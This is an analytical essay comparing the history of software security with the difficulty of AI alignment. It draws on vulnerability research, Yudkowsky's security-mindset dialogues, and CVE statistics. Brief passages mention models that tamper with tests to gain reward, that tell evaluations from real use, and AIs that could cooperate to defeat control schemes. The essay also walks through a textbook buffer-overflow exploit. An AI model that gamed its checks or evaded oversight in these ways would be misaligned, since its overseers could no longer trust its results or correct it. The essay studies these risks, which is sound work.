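# What the record of computer security says about how hard AI alignment is

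## Software flaws, AI alignment and the comparison between them

Computer security is the study of how people make computers do things their owners forbid, and how to stop them. AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, including in situations they did not foresee. Some researchers argue that because skilled attackers have broken most software they seriously tried to break, building an AI system that never misbehaves will probably be very hard. Others reply that the history of software does not apply to alignment, because an aligned system has no adversary inside it looking for weaknesses.

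Judging between them requires some security vocabulary, a rough understanding of how developers build AI models, and one idea from forecasting theory.

### A buffer overflow, step by step

A bug is a flaw in a program that leads to an unexpected outcome. Most bugs are only a nuisance. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner forbids. In *Software Security*, Payer (2021) sets three conditions for a vulnerability: the system has the flaw, the attacker can reach it, and the attacker has the means to exploit it.

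The usual teaching example is the buffer overflow. A buffer is a stretch of memory that a program reserves for data. In C, an old but still widely used programming language, nothing automatically stops a program from writing past the end of a buffer, so the programmer has to check the length every time. *Memory Safety Vulnerabilities*, a chapter of the textbook for Berkeley's computer security course, CS 161, describes a function that reserves eight bytes (a byte holds one character) and fills them using `gets`, which copies in whatever the user types, however long it is.

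When a program calls a function, the computer lays out a small block of memory for it. In the textbook's example the eight-byte buffer comes first. The next four bytes record where the calling function keeps its own block. The four after that hold the return address, which is the location of the instruction to run once the function has finished. An attacker who types sixteen well-chosen bytes covers all of it:

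| Bytes of the input | What they overwrite | What the attacker puts there |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | the buffer | machine instructions |
| 9–12 | the record of the caller's block | filler |
| 13–16 | the return address | the address of the buffer |

Nothing visible happens until the function finishes. The computer then reads the return address, as it always does, and jumps to the buffer, which now holds the attacker's instructions. The program runs them with all the privileges it had before. Eight bytes is not much room for instructions, so an attacker who needs more puts the code after the return address and points the address there instead.

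The missing length check is the bug. It is also a vulnerability if strangers can send the program input, as they can with a public web server. The sixteen bytes are an exploit, an input or program that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A patch is a change to released software that removes a particular flaw. Here it could simply replace `gets` with `fgets`, which stops reading at a length the programmer sets. A vulnerability that an attacker knows about before the maker has a patch is called a zero-day.

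A vulnerability class is all the flaws that share one cause, such as writing past the end of a buffer. Classes matter because engineers can sometimes address the cause. For example, memory safety in a programming language stops programs from reading or writing memory they should not touch, so an attempt to write past the end of a buffer fails even if the programmer forgot to guard against it.

Flaws in the same class can look very different in code. In one CS 161 example, the programmer included a check that rejects any input whose stated length is above eight. An attacker can pass the check by stating a length of minus one, which the copying command then treats as an unsigned number, about four billion. In another example, the buffer is the right size, but the code writes exactly one byte too many. The bug looks harmless because one byte cannot reach the return address. However, that byte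 can slightly shift the record of the caller's block, so that the computer later looks for a return address in memory the attacker controls.

These techniques are old. The Morris worm used an overflow to infect thousands of computers in the late 1980s, and the Code Red worm later took over more than 369,000 machines through an overflow in Microsoft's web server software. The textbook advises assuming that an attacker can exploit any overflow, on the grounds that security researchers have often called an attack far-fetched and then watched it become routine. That is a sensible rule for a programmer, but it should not be used in forecasting as an estimate of how many bugs attackers can exploit.

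### Attackers need one flaw, defenders must leave none

An attacker needs only one usable flaw, while the defender has to prevent every feasible attack. Payer compares this to logic, where "there exists" is much easier to satisfy than "for all".

The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson illustrated the point with numbers in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). Suppose a large product has 1,000,000 bugs, and a tester needs on average 1,000,000,000 hours to find any particular one. Paddy, the attacker, tests for only 1,000 hours a year, but there are so many bugs that he can still expect to find one a year (1,000,000 × 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 1). Brian, the defender, has the source code, a large staff and 10,000,000 hours of testing a year. Anderson credits him with finding 100,000 bugs, so there is only a 10% chance that Paddy's bug is among them.

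The calculation contains an error. At the stated rate, Brian would find about 10,000 bugs in ten million hours, and the chance that he has found Paddy's is 1%. The correction strengthens Anderson's argument, because a defender with ten thousand times the attacker's hours does even worse than Anderson calculated.

What carries the result is the assumption that flaws are plentiful and that different testers find different ones. If a product has few flaws, or if everyone who looks tends to hit the same ones first, the defender's extra hours count for much more. Anderson himself lists three ways out of the trap:

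- Perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security. Paddy then needs a hundred helpers, which is still far less effort than the defence requires.
- One fix may remove many flaws at once. If half the critical bugs are overflows of the kind above, a new compiler (the tool that turns source code into machine instructions) might remove them all. On his model this merely doubles the hours an attacker needs, so a fix of this sort changes the picture only when it removes nearly everything.
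- Engineers can keep the security-critical part of a system so small that they can find all its bugs. Anderson doubted that vendors would do this soon, because it makes life harder for the people who write applications.

"One flaw is enough" is also a simplification for software that engineers have divided into compartments. Payer gives the example of the Chromium web browser, which runs tabs in separate processes and keeps the component that parses web pages in a tightly restricted one. An attacker who takes over that component still has to get past other barriers, so they need to exploit several flaws in a row.

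The asymmetry is defined only once someone has specified which attacks count. They do this with a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker is assumed to know, want and be able to do. Payer gives the example of a Unix computer's login service. An attacker might exploit a coding error to get in without the password, guess passwords as fast as the service allows, or use another privileged program to overwrite the password file. This last attack does not involve the login code. Unix systems once kept scrambled passwords in a file that every user could read, and attackers copied the file and tested guesses against the copy. A limit on login attempts would not have stopped them, because they were not guessing through the login service. The makers of these systems responded by moving the scrambled passwords to a protected file.

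Patching a long list of flaws therefore does not make a system secure. The *Security Mindset* page on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the debate about alignment, says that a person could go on finding and patching weaknesses in a design forever. To claim that a system resists every attack, a defender needs a positive argument that it is secure, based on few assumptions that are each close to certain.

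### How developers make a language model, and what alignment means

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text, and nobody writes out its behaviour line by line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), whose writing team included more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build a model in stages. In pre-training, they feed a huge quantity of text, and often images and audio, through a network of simple connected units. Whenever the model makes a mistake (for a language model, usually a bad guess at the next fragment of text), an algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a lot about language and the world but which developers have not yet adapted to a particular use.

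In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely and penalised behaviour less likely. The reward may come from people's judgements of the answers or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical result is correct. Developers alternate between training and testing until the results satisfy them, then build ordinary software around the model, such as a chat window, web access and filters for harmful content. That software can have buffer overflows like any other, but the model's weights contain no line of code where a programmer forgot to check a length.

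A misaligned model pursues something other than what its developers intend. A model that tries to do a long division and gets it wrong lacks ability, but that doesn't make it misaligned. Suppose a developer who wants working code rewards a model whenever the code it writes passes a set of tests. The training strengthens any behavior that makes the tests pass, including tampering with them. A model that picks up this habit is misaligned, even if it is an excellent programmer.

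Two things complicate any comparison between misalignment and software bugs. A bug is a departure from a specification, and for a small program someone can write that specification down. Developers' intentions for a general-purpose model cover situations they have never thought about, so most of those intentions are unwritten. A clean test result may also be little evidence of how a model will behave after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations.

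### Reference classes

Nobody has yet aligned a system much more capable than people, so there is no direct record of how hard it is. Forecasters in this position often use a reference class, a set of past cases whose outcomes help them estimate the odds in a new one. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes how a forecaster picks a class of similar past projects, works out how their outcomes were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution, at first ignoring whatever seems special about it.

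Flyvbjerg illustrates this with a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who once worked with a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members estimated that they needed another 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long comparable teams had taken from the same stage. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years. This is one anecdote, and people retell it because the forecast came out right, but Flyvbjerg also reports experiments in which people's predictions improved after they looked at how others had done.

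The difficulty is choosing a reference class, which must be broad enough for statistics but narrow enough that the cases are really comparable. Meeting one requirement makes the other harder to meet. Flyvbjerg's own data show how much the choice can matter. Costs overran forecasts by an average of 44.7% for rail projects, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4% for roads. A guided busway is part road and part railway, so a planner who classes it as rail should expect more than twice the overrun of one who classes it as a road, and neither can tell from the figures which class is right. Flyvbjerg concedes that the choice is even harder for new and unfamiliar technologies, which plainly include AI.

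Several writers have compared the difficulty of alignment to that of other problems. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, uses a scale in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that runs from trivial through the steam engine and the Apollo programme to P versus NP, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. He thinks Apollo-level difficulty is still very possible and doubts that alignment is as hard as P versus NP. Even one point on this scale is hard to measure. *How hard a problem is alignment*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, estimates that the safety work on steam engines took roughly 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over some two centuries. Boiler inspectors account for about two thirds of that, so counting only invention and engineering reduces the estimate to about a third.

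Appeals to history can also seem more rigorous than they are. "Outside view" is the common name for reasoning from similar cases, but Daniel Kokotajlo complains in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) that people now use it for many kinds of reasoning that have little to do with reference classes. He recommends dropping the phrase. An analogy that someone finds striking is much weaker evidence than a distribution of outcomes from cases that resemble the new one about as closely as they resemble each other.

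Software security has an advantage over steam engines and moon landings as a comparison, because its record is enormous and much of it is public. Even so, we can't get a single base rate from that record. A browser may work well for its users every day for years, even though every expert team that attacks it manages to break it. Whether it counts as a success depends on whether we judge it by ordinary use or by whether anyone could ever break it. The two camps disagree in large part about which of these standards is relevant to alignment.

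### What the evidence has to settle

1. How common are flaws in software, and how long do they last? Anderson's arithmetic favours the attacker only while flaws are plentiful and different people find different ones. If years of searching and patching run a product's supply down, the record is much less gloomy than a list of break-ins suggests.
2. Can engineers remove whole kinds of flaw? Patching one bug at a time could go on forever, whereas a change of language or design that ends a class would give alignment researchers something to aim for.
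3. How much harm did the flaws do? Software has been full of holes for decades and people run banks and hospitals on it. Either the holes matter less than their number implies, or something other than flawless code has kept the damage down, and it may or may not be there for AI.
4. Does any of this carry over to learned models? The security record concerns programs that people wrote and other people attacked. A language model's behaviour comes out of training, and the worry about misalignment includes cases where nobody is attacking at all.

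## The argument that security's record predicts a hard alignment problem

The best-known version of the argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. In *AI safety mindset*, last edited in August 2017, he wrote that AI safety and computer security call for much the same way of thinking. Security engineers have to defend against intelligent people who look for any flaw, while AI safety researchers have to deal with systems that may be smarter than people and may pursue their aims in ways nobody foresaw. That November he developed the comparison in two fictional dialogues between Coral, a security professional, and Amber, a philanthropist who wants a more reliable internet.

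### Why random testing misses what an attacker finds

In the first dialogue, MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, Amber asks why security should be a separate subject from preventing crashes, which programmers already have to do.

Coral answers by counting inputs. Suppose a program accepts one kilobyte of input per session. That is about 8,000 bits, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰. Suppose the program misbehaves on 10¹⁰⁰ of them. This is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, but it is only one input in every 10²³⁰⁰. At a billion random inputs a second, it would take about 10²³⁰⁰ ÷ 10⁹ = 10²²⁹¹ seconds to hit a bad one, and the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. An adversary who understands the program may still find a bad input, because they aren't choosing inputs at random.

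The sixteen-byte buffer overflow described earlier works the same way on a smaller scale. Four of its bytes are filler and the other twelve need particular values. If only one set of values worked, a random sixteen-byte input would succeed once in 2⁹⁶ tries. At a billion tries a second, that would take about 2.5 trillion years. An attacker instead reads the code, notices the missing length check and works out the twelve bytes.

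But the overflow also shows a weakness in Coral's example. Almost any random input of sixteen bytes would overwrite the return address with rubbish and crash the program. Random testing would never produce the takeover, but it would reveal the bug in seconds. Yudkowsky made up the figure of 10¹⁰⁰, and in his example no other inputs fail in ways that would reveal the bad ones. The figure applies fully only to flaws that show no symptoms until someone triggers them. He partly anticipates this elsewhere in the dialogue, where Coral praises OpenBSD, a project to build a secure operating system, because its developers treat any bug that might crash the system as a critical security hole. A crash proves that they were wrong about how their code behaves, so they don't wait to learn whether an attacker could exploit it.

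Coral also remarks that the optimisation matters more than the adversary, which is the remark that lets Yudkowsky extend the point to AI.

### Ordinary paranoia and security mindset

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier popularised the term "security mindset" for the habit of asking how things can fail. Yudkowsky divides it into two skills. The easier one, which he calls ordinary paranoia, is imagining attacks and blocking each of them. The harder one is looking for the assumptions in your own case for safety and redesigning the system so that it no longer depends on them.

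His example is a file of users' passwords. An ordinary paranoid worries that an attacker will read the file, so they hide it in a special part of the disk. Then they encrypt it and hide the key somewhere else. Amber likes this because the attacker now has to steal two things. Coral asks why not use seven keys in seven places. But the thefts are not independent. An attacker who has stolen the file and the first key has probably found a way to read the disk directly, which gives them the other keys too. Each hiding place also needs extra code, which may contain the bug that lets the attacker in.

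The better solution is to store a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled value that is easy to compute from the password but infeasible to reverse. The computer hashes whatever the user types at login and compares the result with the stored value. It keeps no copy of the password for an attacker to steal.

Hashing passwords removes one assumption but leaves others, as the attacks on Unix password files showed. Coral expects such problems, so the hash is only the first line of defence and protecting the file is the second. Coral would also "salt" the hashes by mixing a different random value into each one, so that an attacker has to guess separately for every account.

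Coral suggests an exercise for learning the harder skill, while doubting that it will work. Write down the facts that your belief in the system's safety depends on, without words such as "fails" or "enough". "Nobody can guess the password" then becomes two statements:

- Every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, meaning that the attacker faces at least 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) equally likely possibilities.
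- No attacker gets more than a trillion (10¹²) tries.

If both are true, the chance of guessing a given password is below one in a thousand. The second statement holds if the system rejects attempts less than a second apart and the attacker keeps going for less than a month over fewer than 300,000 connections. Those conditions allow about 780 billion tries, just under the limit. But none of them would have stopped the Unix attackers. Breaking the claim down this way makes the gap easy to see, but only for someone who thinks to ask where the guessing takes place.

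Yudkowsky wants alignment researchers to work like this. He recalls discussing how to stop an AI system from improving itself too far overnight, while nobody was watching. When the other person said such fast progress was unlikely, Yudkowsky replied that the design should be safe however fast the system improved. The system should measure its own improvement and, past a set amount, suspend itself until a programmer approves. More generally, he says, nobody should run a search that would hurt them if it found something. *AI safety mindset* contains a similar complaint, that people who propose controlling AI systems by setting them against each other rarely ask how the systems might cooperate to defeat the scheme.

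The comparison is much less developed for AI than for passwords, where the example ends in numbers that someone can check. For AI, Yudkowsky tries out the statement that training will only reach a region of possible weights "with properties P", none of which leads the model to kill its programmers. He admits that this isn't yet the kind of statement he is asking for, and nobody can check it until someone specifies P.

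### What robust design costs

In the second dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Amber has invested in a company that plans to build drones that buy and sell goods in countries with poor markets. Its head, Mr Topaz, intends to think about security once he has a prototype. Coral says that a robust version of something this new will take at least 50% more development time than a careless version by the same people with the same tools, or two years more, whichever is less. A two-year project would take at least three years, and a six-year project at least eight. Coral calls this a very optimistic lower bound. Checking takes time, and any tool that speeds up careful work speeds up careless work even more. Coral says OpenBSD can't do a tenth of what the more popular Ubuntu does, because its developers could not review that much code so carefully.

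Yudkowsky offers no data for the estimate. Taken at face value, it is also fairly mild, since many industries accept spending 50% more time for the sake of safety. Most of the dialogue's pessimism is about people. Coral thinks few people have the security mindset, executives and investors can't tell who has it, and an adviser without real authority will lose every argument. The title refers to how slowly a hopeless project's chances improve. If the odds against Mr Topaz are 1,000,000 to 1 and good advice makes them five times better, they are still 200,000 to 1. The same fivefold improvement in odds would raise another project's chance of success from 15% to about 47%.

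So the dialogues contain two forecasts of difficulty. The first is that a project led by people with the mindset will be slow and may still fail. The second is that any other project has no chance, because people without the mindset "always fail" at securing a complex system. The second forecast is hard to test unless we can identify who has the mindset without looking at whose systems survived.

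### A practitioner's version

In 2022 elspood, who had worked in security since September 2000, both attacking and defending systems, published a list of lessons for alignment on LessWrong, also titled *Security Mindset*. The post draws on more experience than the dialogues do. Its author is a little more hopeful about people than Coral is. Most software engineers were hard to teach, but one or two "champions" in a team greatly improved its chances. Leadership support was the most reliable predictor of how many security defects an organisation had, which fits Coral's view that authority matters.

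After a decade of failing to "solve" software security, elspood spent years looking for ways to make it impossible for developers to introduce whole classes of flaw. elspood estimates that these efforts produced workable solutions for only about 80% of web application vulnerabilities. Buffer overflows, for example, disappeared from web applications once programmers no longer had direct access to memory management. It is unclear from the post whether the 80% refers to kinds of flaw or to individual ones. On Anderson's model, removing four fifths of the bugs only multiplies the hours an attacker needs by five, though someone hopeful about alignment could reasonably find such a large, permanent reduction encouraging. elspood doubts that the method would carry over to AI, because restricting what programmers can do would clash with most research agendas.

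The post also contains a guess that only a few non-trivial programs could go a year with a million-dollar bounty on their flaws without someone claiming it. The guess is useful because it includes a specific reward and time limit, so evidence could show it to be wrong. The standard is strict, since one successful claim counts as failure even if the flaw never hurts anyone.

Elspood concludes that software security is probably several orders of magnitude easier than alignment. Security engineers have decades of practice and dozens of known kinds of flaw to learn from, and they still can't produce secure software. Alignment researchers will have few real examples to learn from, and the first may be fatal. Web developers needed a great many before they understood how to prevent even cross-site scripting, which plants hostile code in a web page.

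I would trust elspood more on the first half of that comparison than on the second.

By elspood's own account, the post's view of AI rests on an intuition formed by twenty years of watching how software goes wrong. Even with security breaches, elspood is "ambivalent" about whether they threaten an organisation's existence. The retailer TJX suffered one of the largest data breaches in history, and its share price soon recovered.

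### The argument in numbered premises

Critics have complained that they have nothing fixed to answer. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, write that the AI safety community has no standard argument and no single text that unifies it. The argument from security can at least be put in a form that people can attack piece by piece. This version draws on the dialogues and on elspood's post:

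| | Premise | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nearly every complex program misbehaves on some inputs that its makers did not foresee. | Empirical, about software |
| 2 | Ordinary testing misses many of these inputs, because chance rarely hits them. | Empirical, with some arithmetic behind it |
| 3 | Skilled people who search for such an input usually find one, even when the makers tried hard to prevent it. | Empirical, about software |
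| 4 | Engineers have lasting fixes for only some kinds of flaw, and robust design takes much longer. | Empirical, about software |
| 5 | Something will search a powerful AI system's possible behaviours at least as hard as attackers search software. It may be an attacker, the training process or the system's own planning. | A forecast, partly testable on present models |
| 6 | Bad behaviours in a trained model are about as plentiful and as easy to find as flaws in code. | Empirical in principle, an analogy until someone measures it |
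| 7 | The first serious failure of a sufficiently capable system may leave nobody able to correct it. | A forecast with no direct record |
| | Developers who build such a system the way companies build ordinary software should therefore expect to fail. | Inference |

The first four premises aren't about AI, so the conclusion wouldn't follow from them even if they were all certain. Premises 5 and 6 connect security to AI, but the security record can't establish either of them. Premise 7 rules out the usual remedy of releasing a product and patching it, though it doesn't make flaws more likely. Coral accepts that remedy for software that can't do much damage, and says that fixing bugs as they turn up is often the better use of limited resources. If premise 7 is false, AI developers could do the same, and the argument would imply a long and expensive series of repairs.

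Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares made a broader case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they argue that developers grow AI models without understanding them, and that training is very unlikely to produce the narrow set of drives compatible with human flourishing. Their main analogy in the summary is evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar provided energy. People then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides no energy.

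The book's argument resembles the kilobyte example because both compare a small set of outcomes with a vast number of possibilities. But Coral's program behaves well on almost every input, and the danger is that a search will find the exceptions, whereas in the book's argument the good outcomes are rare. A reader could accept premises 1 to 4 and still reject the book's claim about training, or accept that claim without considering how often people break into web servers.

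### Do security people only notice the failures?

A writer who posts as lc challenged the evidence itself in 2023, in *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism*. "POC || GTFO" is a rude demand that people show a proof of concept, meaning a working demonstration of an attack, or leave. lc says that nobody notices when a large company doesn't suffer a ransomware attack, and that people call security standards horrific although online banking works nearly all the time. Researchers face no consequences for warning of a flaw that turns out not to matter, lc argues, because everyone has forgotten the warning three years later, and they get no credit for correctly saying that a flaw is harmless. Alarm also raises salaries and gives journalists a story, and the profession attracts people who already believe that insecurity is a large problem.

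Novices are also bad at imagining what defenders do, according to lc. They keep devising attacks that "almost" work but fail because competent engineers anticipated them. One of lc's examples is Rowhammer, an attack that corrupts data in a memory chip by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. In lc's view, it sounds alarming but usually fails in practice because of small technical details. Chess players use the term "seeing ghosts" for this kind of worry about threats that aren't on the board.

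How much this damages the argument depends on the premise. It hardly affects premise 1, because a single working exploit proves that a program has a flaw, no matter how many failed attempts went unreported. It affects premise 3 more, because that premise says skilled searchers *usually* succeed. To support it, we need to know how many serious attempts failed, and we can't learn that from news of break-ins. Beliefs about harm are affected most. A former fraud-prevention consultant made a related point in the comments on the second dialogue, saying that banks lose some money to fraud every year and may be right to tolerate the loss instead of buying all the protection that experts recommend.

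The record is also biased in the other direction, because it leaves out some failures. A company that never detects a break-in looks like a company that never had one. Insiders can also have reasons to hide flaws. One of elspood's employers threatened to dismiss any developer who marked a security defect as closed without fixing it, which suggests that some had been doing so.

lc's remedy is to withhold credit until someone demonstrates the attack, and an imagined conversation shows how this would help. A partygoer warns the programmer of fingerd, a network service of the 1980s, that the C language lets attackers corrupt memory. The partygoer guesses that they would overwrite the program's own instructions. The programmer protects the instructions, attackers come in another way, and much of the internet goes down.

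In a second version, the programmer demands a working exploit. The partygoer spends eight weeks on it, discovers that the original idea was wrong, and returns with an input that overruns a 64-byte password buffer and reaches a return address 800 bytes further on. They agree to stop the computer from running anything stored in that part of memory. This defence is better because it addresses an attack that exists, but the attacker still takes down the internet by stringing together pieces of code already in the program.

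The story supports lc's point about vague warnings, but it does little to show that software is safer than its reputation. The partygoer was right from the start that fingerd was insecure, but wrong about how an attack would work and what would stop it. lc even agrees with Yudkowsky that both characters' underlying mistake was not changing the language or the compiler to make memory corruption impossible.

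Defenders of the security analogy have replied that someone who says a program has a particular flaw should demonstrate it, but someone who merely doubts that a program is flawless needs no exploit, because so many confident makers have been wrong before. This seems right for software, and it means that premises 1 to 3 don't need a demonstration in each case. It helps much less with premises 5 and 6. The doubt is based on a long history of broken programs, and the two sides disagree about whether that history applies to AI, so it is fair to demand demonstrations for these premises.

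Demanding the full catastrophe as proof would be a mistake, though. Cryptographers were already holding a conference on defences against quantum computers in 2006, when the available demonstration of the threat was a machine that had factored 15. They had a mathematical argument that a larger machine would break widely used codes, and the small experiment showed that the method worked. A comment on lc's post ranks what might count as comparable evidence for misalignment. The best would be a consumer product that works against its maker's intentions, followed by failures that researchers produce with standard machine-learning tools, and then by failures that appear only under contrived training or testing conditions.

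## Counts and long-run studies of software vulnerabilities

Most public figures on software flaws come from the CVE list (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a catalogue that gives each reported vulnerability its own number. The list is an obvious source of evidence that flaws are common, but it is a poor guide to how many remain, because it includes only flaws that someone has already found.

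### The yearly count

Eric Rescorla noted in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) that ICAT, a US government index that uses CVE numbers, added 1,307 vulnerabilities in 2002. The technology news site The Stack reports 48,185 vulnerabilities for 2025, based on an analysis by Jerry Gamblin of Cisco. Estonia's information security authority, RIA, puts the increase over 2024 at about 20% in *2025 brought another record number of vulnerabilities*.

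The total for 2026 was already about twice as high by mid-November. In *100.000 CVEs*, Cornelißen (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 records on 13 November, while the tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning.

Analysts disagree about the total even for a finished year. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, counted 49,972 CVEs for 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026). Totals differ partly because some analysts include numbers that the list's managers later rejected. Jericho (2026), in *What do 2025 CVE numbers mean*, adds that the list contains duplicates that even experienced analysts struggle to spot, and stability bugs listed as vulnerabilities.

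These are small problems compared with the doubling in 2026. Software can't have become twice as flawed in a year, since most of the code in use already existed. The change was in the searching, and VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the new records to people hunting for flaws with AI tools. Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) reports that a July update to Google's Chrome browser fixed 433 flaws, compared with 11 in an equivalent update a year earlier, and that Google had found 401 of the 433 itself. Someone who saw only the two totals might conclude that Chrome had become about forty times worse.

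FIRST's forecasters did not anticipate the increase either. In February, their median forecast for 2026 was 59,427 CVEs, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026). By June they expected about 66,000. The actual count is still inside the February interval, but such a wide interval mostly shows that past totals are little help in forecasting when the amount of searching changes.

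Changes in record-keeping also affect the count. The developers of Linux, the operating system that runs most web servers, gained the right to issue their own CVE numbers in February 2024. They then numbered thousands of routine bug fixes, according to Epoch AI (2026). Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) mentions other organisations adding old records, and says the count often dips because analysts are on holiday or ill. People also use AI assistants to write throwaway programs whose flaws are never recorded.

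The list does show that knowing how to prevent a kind of flaw doesn't make it disappear. More than 8,000 of the 2025 records, about one in six, were for cross-site scripting, the web page flaw that elspood says developers were slow to understand. Programmers have known for decades that they can prevent it by cleaning up any text from users before putting it in a page. Cisco Talos' *Patch, track, repeat* attributes roughly 10,000 of the year's records to cross-site scripting and two other familiar kinds of flaw.

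### How many flaws anyone exploits

As far as anyone can tell, attackers use very few of the flaws on the list. According to Cornelißen, VulnCheck puts the share at about 1.4% and says it has stayed there during the surge. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google's threat researchers found only 127 exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, which is about 0.3% of that year's records. Each group can only count the attacks it hears about, so both figures are minimums.

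The sources also disagree about whether exploitation is rising. If the share of flaws exploited stays at 1.4% while the total doubles, the number exploited doubles too. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, an annual rate about two thirds higher than in 2025. But in July Business Standard found no rise in the list of exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. The safest reading is that exploitation has grown no faster than discovery.

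An attacker may ignore a flaw because it is too hard to use, because most owners patched it in time, or because the same product had an easier one, so the 1.4% is not the share of flaws that are dangerous. The figure should reassure someone deciding what to patch first more than someone who needs a system to withstand a determined attacker. It is almost no evidence of how often skilled people fail when they seriously try, since nobody seriously tried to exploit most of the other 98.6%.

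### Does the supply run down?

If a program has a fixed number of flaws and each has the same chance of discovery in any given month, people will find many at first and fewer as the supply shrinks. Rescorla looked for this decline. He wrote the rate of discovery as A × e^(−t/θ), where A is the rate at release, t is the time since release, and θ is the average time before someone finds a flaw. Adding up all the discoveries this predicts gives the total number of flaws:

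N = A × θ

For example, if people initially find flaws at a rate of 12 a year and a flaw lasts four years on average, the program started with 48. If the rate never falls, the average lifetime θ is infinite and so is the estimated supply. Finding and patching a flaw then makes no noticeable difference to how many are left.

Rescorla gathered 1,678 flaws from ICAT and examined four operating systems: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. He fitted lines and curves to the data and found no statistically significant decline for any of the four. He also grouped flaws by the year they entered the code, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a clear downward trend.

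This led him to question the practice of publishing flaws at all. Publishing a flaw with its patch helps owners protect themselves, but it also tells every attacker about the flaw. On his model, publishing reduces the expected harm only if

p × (private harm + public harm) > public harm

where p is the chance that a malicious person would otherwise rediscover the flaw, private harm is what they would do while it was still secret, and public harm is what attackers do after publication. If private harm is a quarter of public harm, p has to be above 80%. A program with a practically endless supply of flaws would have a much lower p, because two people would rarely find the same one.

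But Rescorla showed only that he couldn't rule out a constant rate. Solaris, FreeBSD and Red Hat all had downward slopes, each with about a 17% probability of arising by chance. The four systems had between 39 and 111 flaws each, and a real but modest decline would often look like this in samples that small. ICAT also didn't record when a flaw entered the code, so he had to infer the date from the earliest version it listed as affected.

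Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), solved the problem of dating vulnerabilities by studying OpenBSD, the security-focused operating system that Coral praises in Yudkowsky's dialogue. Its developers keep a public record of every change, so they could trace each flaw to the release that introduced it. They followed fifteen versions from May 1998 to November 2005 and found 140 reported vulnerabilities, of which 87 (62%) were already in the first version they studied. At least 61% of the lines in the last version also dated from the first, so this doesn't mean the old code was unusually bad.

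For those 87 original flaws, reports did become rarer:

| | Start of the study | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reports per day | 0.051 | 0.024 |
| Average wait for the next report | about 20 days | about 42 days |

Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that 67.6% of the original flaws had been found by the end of the study. That implies a total of about 129, with about 42 still undiscovered. Progress was slow, since half of the 87 known flaws took more than 2.6 years to find. The system's developers had carried out an extensive security audit before the study began.

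The decline seems solid, but the estimate of 42 is much less certain. Ozment and Schechter tried seven models, and only one fitted acceptably. They sometimes had to count a bundle of fixes as a single flaw, which they warn could make the number of remaining flaws seem to fall faster than it did. They also had no measure of how many people were searching for flaws, or how hard. And they chose OpenBSD because its developers cared so much about security. If even OpenBSD had shown no decline, there would have been little hope for other systems, but a decline in OpenBSD doesn't mean that ordinary software improves too.

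A later study by Shi, Zou and colleagues, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time*, extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. Consistent with the general pattern, both became less vulnerable with time, although today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors.

Vulnerability counts are still hard to interpret without a measure of effort. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla (the project behind Firefox), 66 for the Apache web server and 21 for Tomcat, a related product. For Mozilla and Tomcat, the number of people fixing flaws rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. More flaws may bring in more people to fix them, but a shortage of people could also make it look as if a project were running out of flaws.

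### The quiet months after release

In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) examined 700 releases of 38 popular packages, including operating systems, browsers and servers. They found that the time from release to the first publicly reported exploitable flaw was longer than the time from the first flaw to the second. The opposite would be expected if the easiest flaws were found first.

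In 431 releases (62%), the first wait was longer than the second. This should happen about half the time if the chance of discovery never changed, and less than half the time if the supply of flaws were running down from the start. The median release went 110 days before its first reported flaw, and the median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54. The 1.54 figure is somewhat suspect, because Clark and colleagues report medians of 1.23 for open-source releases and 1.48 for closed-source ones, and an overall median would normally fall between the two.

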